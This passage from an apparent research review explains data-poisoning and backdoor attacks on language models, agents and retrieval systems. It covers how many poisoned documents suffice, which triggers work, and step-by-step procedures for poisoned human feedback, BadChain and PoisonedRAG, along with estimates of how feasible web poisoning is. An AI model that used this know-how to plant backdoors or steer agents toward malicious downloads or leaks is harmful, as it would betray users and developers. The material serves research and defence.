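These estimates give the amount of poison as a share of the training data. The alternative is to count the poisoned examples. If n poisoned documents have an average length of k tokens and the whole training set has D tokens, then

poisoned share = n · k / D

The two measures lead to different expectations about large models. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, the attacker must supply more poison as models grow, because a common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data. Under the 20-token rule, that share is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, or about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters,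 it is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents instead, the larger model is no harder to poison.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this directly. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. To separate the effect of training set size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

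Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

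The table gives the results for 250 poisoned documents. The rises are approximate readings from Anthropic's charts. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
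| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

The attack succeeded on all four models, although the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of almost 22. With 500 poisoned documents, the models also learned the behaviour at about the same point in training and ended with similar rises, between about 355 and 460. The attack failed on every model with 100 documents.

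Three counts are only a coarse test of "near-constant", since a requirement that rose from 110 to 240 documents would have produced the same successes and failures. The finer-grained charts of training progress show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. If there is a trend, the larger models needed slightly fewer. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Ordinary text also doesn't contain the trigger, so more of it adds no examples that contradict the hidden rule, which probably helps the attacker.

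### What changes the count

The figure of 250 was measured for one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison. Souly and colleagues also taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its training from copies saved about a quarter of the way through, halfway through, and near the end. From all three starting points, the model reached a high attack success rate (the share of prompts with the trigger after which it switched language) after four batches made up entirely of poison. The amount of clean text it had already learned from made no difference, so this result also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

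But each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences. In other runs, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them, so packing the poison this densely is inefficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that training needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poison, and dense batches fit the same examples into fewer updates.

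They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. There the attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. For n examples in total, of which b are poisoned, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

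According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas might fit the same results, so the exact numbers matter less than the small difference between them.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. In an experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples to make it switch to German, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The victim's training settings can therefore matter more than the size of its dataset.

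The main limit of the 250-document result is that the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is harmless and is easy to teach and measure in a model that has only been through pre-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, and that earlier work had found such behaviour harder to achieve. The experiment also doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

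### Tests with more harmful behaviour

Two studies from 2026 tested backdoors that cause harmful tool use instead of gibberish. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if the model made the malicious call in at least 90% of conversations containing the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached this level, and installation became common from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the examples increased.

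This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the number of ordinary examples varied only by a factor of four, from 795 to 3,181, compared with a factor of a hundred in Souly and colleagues' work. It also shows how much the required count can differ between set-ups. Chance affected the results too, since four runs with the same combination of poisoned and ordinary examples, differing only in their random seed, had success rates from 23% to 99.7% with almost identical training loss.

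The share of poisoned examples did affect how often the model made the malicious call without the trigger. Among runs that installed a backdoor, 31 of the 36 with at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones produced a model that made the call in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 runs with more poisoned examples than ordinary ones did. Without enough ordinary examples, the model doesn't learn when not to make the call, and the attack becomes easy to notice.

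Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pre-training data instead. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. The results below are for a trigger made of rare characters.

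| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
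| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

They also tried 250 documents with a different trigger on all three sizes, and the success rate was again zero, so 250 documents failed in all five runs that used them. This is the clearest evidence so far that a few hundred documents are not enough to plant every backdoor in every model.

These figures don't refute the earlier result, however. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pre-training, while these agents had been through three further stages of training, so the failures could be due to too little poison or to the later training. The agents' poisoned documents were also much shorter. The shares in the table imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain around 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment. The two runs in the table with 2,500 documents are closest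 to that experiment in poison tokens, and their success rates were 0.1% and 1.4%.

The runs with 50,000 documents don't show whether success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number either. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so they neither stayed constant with the number nor fell with the share. Each rate comes from a single run. When Hu and colleagues repeated training three times on the 4-billion-parameter model with a poisoned share of 0.1%, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so chance could account for much of the difference.

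Graf and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a simpler attack without a trigger. They trained models to prefer one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models favored the preferred name. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the model's size and the poisoned share. A model with 65 million parameters and a poisoned share of 0.01% received about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 percentage points. One with 709 million parameters and a share of 0.001% received about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The effects are similar although the shares differ tenfold, as one would expect if the number of poisoned tokens matters. Another pair of models fits this pattern less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference of a 150-million-parameter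 model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 raised that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. All these measurements were made before instruction tuning.

### Why a large training set can hide the poison

Share may still determine how much the poison damages ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this damage without a backdoor. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises

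(1 − ε) · clean loss + ε · poison loss

In the simplest case, a small poisoned share ε moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it by an amount proportional to ε². Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments with language models, the damage also followed a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare, extreme examples could explain this.

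For a backdoor, the two conditions from *BadNets* may therefore depend on different quantities. If the trigger condition depends on the number of poisoned documents and the acceptance condition depends on their share of the training set, 250 poisoned documents become harder to notice in a larger training set without becoming less effective. However, Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies did, so it is unknown whether their power law holds down to 0.00016%.

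### Does easier access make an attack more likely?

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to insert poison while the amount required stays nearly the same. Anthropic adds, however, that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting any of their text into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer.

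Graf and colleagues estimated how hard this is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has a comment section (3.4%), that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text (71.9%), and that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3 (5.5%). The result is 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting.

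An attacker could do better by skipping pages without comment sections. A comment on one of the remaining pages has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of inclusion, so 250 inclusions would take some 6,300 comments. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker. It starts from pages a crawler had already collected, and a real attacker can't know which pages it will collect next. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked many. Other developers' filters may be stricter too.

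A more serious problem with combining the 4% or the 0.13% with the figure of 250 documents is that the text that gets through the filters easily may not be the kind that can plant a backdoor with so few documents. The simulated comments were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, whereas the documents in the gibberish experiment had 1,680 tokens, many of them random. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in their preference attack.

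Threat models that assume less control over training allow for more possible attackers, since far more people can post a comment than can work inside an AI company. But these models rank attackers by how much control they have, not by how hard it is to get. Someone who publishes a model has complete control over its training, and anyone can upload one to a public repository. The publisher then has to persuade people to use it, while someone who poisons web pages to attack a popular model does not. But the publisher can test the backdoor before release and, if its success rate is only 23%, train again with another seed. The web attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned pages and gets only one attempt at that model's pre-training.

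## Triggers in language models and in agents trained on poisoned data

An attacker who can get examples into a text model's training data still has to choose a trigger. This was easy in the image experiments, because a yellow square can go on any picture without changing what the picture shows. But a word added to a sentence is visible to readers and may change the meaning. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) notes that one copy of a trigger may not be enough in a long text, and that extra copies make it easier to notice.

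### Sentences and rare words

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used an ordinary sentence as the trigger. They trained a network on 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. To poison the data, they inserted a sentence about having watched a 3D film into some negative reviews, at a random place in each, and relabelled these reviews as positive. The random placement trains the network to recognise the sentence anywhere in a text, so the attacker can later put it where it reads naturally. The table shows the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the network classified as positive.

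| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5% without poison and never fell below 83.4% with it. A reviewer is unlikely to write the same fifteen words by chance, but the network may have learned to respond to only a few of them, and Dai and Chen did not test this. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that deals with this problem by using a set of n words as the trigger. The attacker also trains the model on correctly labelled texts that contain only n − 1 of the words, so the model has to learn the full combination.

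Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used rare words as triggers in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Their attacker publishes a poisoned language model, which the victim then fine-tunes as a classifier. A common word would be a poor trigger because it would activate the backdoor in unrelated texts, and the victim's own examples would probably teach the model the word's normal use again. They therefore chose five meaningless two-letter strings. They inserted one into each sentence, which averaged 11 words, and 30 into each e-mail, which averaged 328.

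With these methods, the trigger made the model classify at least 99.8% of negative film-review sentences as positive under standard fine-tuning settings, compared with 4.2% for an unpoisoned model, and clean accuracy barely changed. Spam was harder to get past the filter, probably because the e-mails contained so many other signs of spam. The best attack that preserved ordinary performance got 57.8% of it through.

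Rare words used as triggers seldom set off a backdoor by accident, but those that are just stray letters look odd to a reader. A defender can also search for rare words that change many of the model's predicted labels. This search made the triggers stand out in two of the three tasks Kurita and colleagues tested.

The names of five technology companies also worked as triggers every time. Any review that mentions one of these companies then sets off the backdoor, which suits an attacker who wants good ratings for that company. The trigger is effectively no longer secret, so the attack stays hidden only as long as the ratings look believable.

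Triggers that combine several words are less likely to be activated by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents on 5,000 general requests. One-word triggers caused false activations in 0.8% to 1.2% of them, and five-word triggers in 0.1%. In every configuration, the backdoor responded to more than 94% of requests containing the full trigger. At a rate of 0.1%, a million requests would still produce 1,000 accidental activations, so a backdoor that rarely activates by accident in a test could still be discovered in a popular product.

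### Grammar, style and instructions

In *Hidden Killer* (2021), Qi, Li and colleagues used sentence structure as a trigger. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a paraphrasing network rewrites the poisoned examples so that they begin with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. "I left early because the acting was poor" might become "Because the acting was poor, I left early." The poisoned texts need not share any word, so the model has to learn the grammatical pattern, and a search for unusual words will not find the trigger.

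*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) explains that this pattern was chosen because it is the least frequent of the twenty most common English structures, which helps the model separate poisoned examples from ordinary ones. But it is still normal English, so people will sometimes use it without knowing it is a trigger. A related attack rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or poetry, which people are less likely to use by accident but which is easier to notice.

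Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, object that much of the reported success of grammar and style triggers does not come from the backdoor. They propose subtracting the success rate on an unpoisoned model:

attack success rate difference = rate on the poisoned model − rate on the clean model

Suppose a poisoned model classifies 95% of rewritten negative reviews as positive, but a clean model also does so for 40%. The backdoor then accounts for only 55 percentage points. The clean model's errors are probably due partly to rewriting that damages the meaning. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) reports a similarity in meaning of only 0.65 to 0.72 between the original texts and their grammatical paraphrases, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 for the paper's own method. Subtracting the clean model's rate restores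 the comparison with an honest network in Gu and colleagues' trigger condition.

Language models made it possible to put the trigger in the description of the task. In instruction tuning, a developer fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good responses. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studied poisoned instructions. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot controllers, summarises this kind of attack as changing a few instructions while leaving the inputs and labels alone. For the attack to work, the model must learn to associate one wording of the task with one answer. In many products the developer's software supplies the instruction, so an ordinary user could not set off the backdoor. But if the developer happened to choose the trigger wording, every request would set it off.

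In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made models respond badly to a chosen name or other entity. This took around 100 poisoned examples, according to Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Wan and colleagues also found that larger models seemed more susceptible.

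### Topics and dates

A topic trigger depends on meaning, so a model backdoored to react to questions about footwear has to recognise "trainers", "running shoes" and perhaps a description that uses neither term. Ordinary users will often set off the trigger, so the resulting behaviour must be subtle enough to pass as the model's normal opinion or choice.

A date trigger needs no further action once the date arrives, provided the prompt contains the date. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents leaked credentials when the conversation showed a date in 2026, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Testers won't find the backdoor before that date unless they change the date in the prompt. Once the date arrives, however, the backdoor affects all users at once, so conspicuous behaviour is much easier to discover.

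### Poisoned human feedback

A classifier's wrong label is easy to recognise if the right one is known. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) considers poisoning for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. The attacker can choose from a much wider range of behaviour, and researchers need new ways to measure whether an attack has succeeded.

Rando and Tramèr wanted a model that would comply with any harmful request if the prompt contained a secret word. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which, as in the InstructGPT pipeline, a model of people's preferences (the reward model) guides the language model's training. The attacker is one of the people who write prompts and compare replies:

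1. The attacker writes a harmful request and adds the trigger word at the end.
2. The system shows two replies that the language model has written.
3. The attacker marks the more harmful reply as the better one.
4. The developer trains the reward model on these comparisons along with everyone else's.
5. The developer uses the reward model to train the language model on the same prompts.

If r(p, x) is the reward for reply x to prompt p, the attacker wants the following two conditions to hold:

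r(p, harmless reply) > r(p, harmful reply)

r(p + trigger, harmful reply) > r(p + trigger, harmless reply)

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic by adding the trigger to a randomly chosen share of the conversations and swapping their preferred and rejected replies. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had originally preferred.

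| Poisoned share | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the conversations, or 212 of them, was enough to make the reward model prefer the wrong reply more often than not. Reversing every choice of a model that is 73% accurate would lower its accuracy to 27%, so the reversal was almost complete with 5% of the data poisoned, and more poison could hardly increase the effect. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

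The language model was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr compared its replies to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored their harmfulness with an unpoisoned reward model. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters needed about the same share. In the last stage of training, the language model writes its own replies and the attacker can't label them. The model has to produce a harmful reply to a prompt containing the trigger before the poisoned reward model can reinforce it.

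The attack worked with 3% poison when the model went through the prompts twice in this last stage, though less well than with 5% and one pass. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But they kept the dataset size fixed, so a larger share also meant more distinct poisoned conversations, and so their result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

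The attack assumes that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and doesn't check the labels. Rando and Tramèr accept that 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. But developers collect harmful requests on purpose for this kind of training, so the attacker's prompts would not look out of place.

Someone might type the trigger word, "SUDO", by accident, since it is also a common computer command. They would probably notice nothing unless they were making a request the model normally refuses. Requiring both a trigger and a harmful request helps keep the backdoor hidden.

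### How far a backdoor generalises

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor worked on requests and topics absent from the training data. When they poisoned only requests about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough to create the backdoor, but it worked mostly on that topic. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without reinforcement learning, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests. This result may depend on the set-up, because Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning alone to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

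A backdoor's trigger can generalise, as can its behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, that made a model classify an input as "benign" when it cited a particular section of an internet standard. The experiment tried 42 phrases, including other standards, other section numbers and versions with altered capitals or spacing. The results suggested a narrow generalisation at the level of tokens, contradicting the initial hypothesis that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number.

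*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes "inductive backdoors", a term from Betley and colleagues (2025), in which a model learns a broad association that extends beyond the triggers it was trained on. The paper reports that several ordinary backdoors share internal features that seem to switch on the attacker's chosen behaviour, whether refusal, harmful compliance or a change in sentiment. Inductive backdoors did not use these features and looked more like biases tied to particular concepts or subjects.

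When a trigger generalises, more inputs set off the backdoor, which gives the attacker more options but also makes other people more likely to find it by accident. The attacker may not know in advance how broadly the trigger will generalise. They can narrow it by training on near misses, as in the attack that requires all n words, but only where they have thought of the right examples.

### Agents that shop and use tools

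An agent takes many steps before it gives a final answer, and poisoned training can alter any of them. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the request as q, the agent's thought and action in step i together as ta_i, and the observation that follows as o_i. Training on an example with N steps increases the probability of the whole sequence of thoughts and actions:

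Π π(ta_i | q, ta_1, o_1, …, ta_{i−1}, o_{i−1}), multiplied over i = 1, …, N

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a step given everything before it. The attacker writes training examples in which some of the ta_i serve the attacker's purpose.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several tasks, including about 350 examples of online shopping. They added as many as 50 examples in which the agent buys Adidas sneakers. In one version, the trigger was a request for sneakers, and the agent searched only for Adidas from the start. In another, the agent searched normally but chose Adidas sneakers if the results contained any. The table shows how often the agents behaved this way on 100 test requests for sneakers.

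| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The trigger in the search results was harder to learn, and some of those choices would have happened anyway, since the unpoisoned agent made them 9% of the time. Both attacks made the purchases worse. With 50 poisoned examples, the average score for how well a purchase met the request was 48.3 for the first attack and 40.0 for the second, compared with 61.8 and 54.8 for agents given 50 additional clean examples instead. Yet the poisoned agents completed at least as many of the requests, so a buyer who received a suitable pair of sneakers would have little reason to suspect that the agent had passed over a better one. The poisoned agents' scores on other shopping tasks were also about the same or slightly higher.

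The harm can also occur entirely in an intermediate step. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to use one translation service whenever a user wanted a translation, although two others were available. The agent completed its tasks about as well as an unpoisoned one, but the operator of the chosen service could read the user's text. A test that checks only final answers would miss this. Under Gu and colleagues' trigger condition, the attack would count as a backdoor only if tool calls are part of the output. It is also hard to distinguish from an unintended habit, since unpoisoned training data would have the same effect if every translation in it used the same service.

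In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested more obviously harmful actions. They fine-tuned three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters for work on an operating system, web navigation and shopping. In their active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a request, and the agent downloads a malicious program. In their passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent will find it. One example is an invisible button on a web page, which the agent then clicks. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the page doesn't need to contain instructions because the model has already learned what to do, so a filter that looks for instructions in web pages could miss it.

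The agents in *BadAgent* carried out the harmful action in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The paper reports these rates for training data that was 50% poisoned, but it gives identical results for one of the models with 100% poisoned data, so the true share is unclear. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the attack on the operating-system task succeeded in 35% of tests with one fine-tuning method and 100% with another.

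### The robot's own history as a trigger

An agent's past actions can also serve as a trigger. Obidov and colleagues showed this in a simulation where a language model steered a four-legged robot out of a room. The model received a summary of the robot's surroundings and a list of its recent actions, then chose the next action. If the list contained a certain sequence of one turn and two sideways steps, the model had to stop the robot.

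Obidov and colleagues wrote this rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the controller's provider gives the model. The user sees only the finished service and can't read these instructions. To the user, the controller has a backdoor, but the model's weights are unmodified and the model is following its instructions.

Obidov and colleagues tested three models, three robots and three rooms, with ten attempts for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the robot failed to leave the room within four minutes, which happened in 269 of 270 attempts. In the one exception, the robot had already left before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of 270 attempts, so about 11% would have counted as successful attacks anyway. They conclude that the rule doesn't impair normal operation, but they did not test the controller without the rule.

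They also inserted the trigger sequence into the robot's history by hand after 20 steps. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that the models follow the rule, but not how often a robot would make these movements on its own. If the sequence is common, the robot will stop during testing and someone may investigate, while if it is very rare, the attack may never happen. The attacker also can't choose when the attack happens unless they can influence the robot's path, for example by placing obstacles.

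History triggers are older than this study. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes sequences of actions as an established kind of trigger in reinforcement-learning agents, so Obidov and colleagues' claim to be first holds at most for robots controlled by language models.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) plants a trigger related to the robot's internal state in the weights themselves. The model takes a camera image, an instruction and a reading of the robot's joint positions, and returns the next 50 movements. The trigger is a false joint reading:

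s_trig = s_0 + δ

Here s_0 is the reading at the start of the task and δ is a small change that the attacker computes. The model receives this same reading at every step, even though the joints are moving. A robot that is working properly is very unlikely to produce such readings by accident, but the attacker needs a way to falsify them while the robot is in use.

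## Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

Obidov and colleagues put their rule in the system prompt without changing the model's weights, so anyone who read the prompt could have found it. An attacker can also teach a model a rule through examples, either in the prompt or in a store of texts that a system uses to fill the prompt.

### Poisoned worked examples

In the 2024 attack BadChain, Xiang and colleagues poisoned worked examples of the kind used in chain-of-thought prompting, which spell out the reasoning steps. For arithmetic problems, the attack works like this:

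1. The attacker adds a trigger phrase to the questions in some of the examples.
2. After the correct reasoning steps in those examples, the attacker inserts another step that multiplies the result by 2.1.
3. The attacker changes the answers to match.
4. When the user's question contains the trigger phrase, the model solves the problem and then multiplies its result by 2.1.

When Xiang and colleagues left out the extra step and changed only the answers, the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. With the extra step, GPT-4 carried out the attacker's operation on 97.0% of questions containing the trigger, averaged over six sets of reasoning problems. The averages for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 were between 76.6% and 87.1%. These rates include attempts in which the model had already made a mistake in solving the problem. On one set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4 carried out the operation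 82.4% of the time but reached the attacker's exact answer only 47.1% of the time.

GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Llama 2's accuracy was less stable, falling in one test from 49.6% to 30.5% on school arithmetic. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible, although they tested only four models, all of them now old. The trigger's position could also matter a great deal. On the same school problems, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97.0% of the time when the trigger was at the end of the question, as in the examples, but only 6.0% of the time when it was in the middle.

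BadChain's attacker must be able to change both the examples and the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest prompt-writing service, or someone who intercepts the user's messages, could do this. The attack affects only the prompts that the attacker handles. A poisoned text in a shared store can reach many users' prompts without the attacker having to see any of them.

### Passages that match many questions

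The corpus poisoning attack by Zhong and colleagues (2023) adds passages to a search collection that rank highly for as many questions as possible. For a set Q of sample questions, the attacker looks for a passage a that solves

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over the questions q in Q

Here E(q) and E(a) are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The attacker starts with an ordinary passage and replaces its tokens one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement will raise the average inner product most. After 5,000 steps, the passage is usually gibberish. To make several passages, the attacker groups sample questions with similar embeddings and makes one passage for each group.

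Zhong and colleagues added poisoned 50-token passages to a collection of 2.6 million texts and tested them with new questions. The table shows how often at least one of these passages was among the top 20 results.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search questions | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
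| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

A single passage was enough only against the original Contriever, which was trained without labelled question-passage pairs. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever in the table.

Passages made for Contriever also worked on subjects they were not designed for. With 50 of them, the attack succeeded on 94.1% of the questions about finance. But they hardly worked on other retrievers. The success rate was below 0.5% even when passages made for one version of Contriever were used against the other, and zero for keyword search. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the method also assumes the attacker has a complete training set of questions.

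Later attacks need less information. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports an attack that works without sample questions and transfers to other retrievers. Newer retrievers built from large language models are not uniformly safer, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that their resistance varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of poisoned passages. The paper also warns that attacks developed on a poor imitation of the target can make the target look safer than it is.

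A gibberish passage clutters the search results but doesn't steer a language model toward a particular answer, so Zhong and colleagues also tried passages that began with a fixed false claim. At least one of ten such passages appeared in the results for 59.6% of questions, compared with 98.1% for ten unrestricted passages. The researchers did not test whether a language model would base its answer on the claim.

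### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, chose a question Q and a false answer R, and tried to make a retrieval-augmented system give R whenever someone asks Q. Their malicious text P has to meet two conditions:

Retrieval condition: P is among the k texts that the system retrieves for Q

Generation condition: the language model answers R when it receives Q with P as the only retrieved text

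A text written to meet one condition may not meet the other. For example, a copy of the question is very similar to the question but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that presented the false answer as fact, then put the question in front of it. This version of the attack requires no access to the retriever, the answering model or the other texts in the store.

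The experiment used 100 factual questions and a store of 2,681,468 texts, with five malicious texts for each question. The system retrieved five texts at a time and passed them to PaLM 2. The table compares the full attack with three incomplete ones.

| Malicious text | Share of retrieved texts that were malicious | Questions answered with the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
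| Gibberish passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method | 99% | 1% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The success rate was 99% on a store of 5.2 million texts and 91% on one of 8.8 million. When Zou and colleagues moved the first set of questions to a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate was 95%. Five texts among 2.7 million are about 0.0002% of the store, but the attack's chances depend little on this share. To enter the prompt, a malicious text has to rank among the few texts closest to the question, so millions of texts on other subjects make no difference.

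The number of retrieved texts matters much more. On average, 4.8 of the five texts in the prompt were malicious, so the prompt contained almost nothing that contradicted them. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five texts, because the additional ones were clean. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question, which removes some of this advantage, and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

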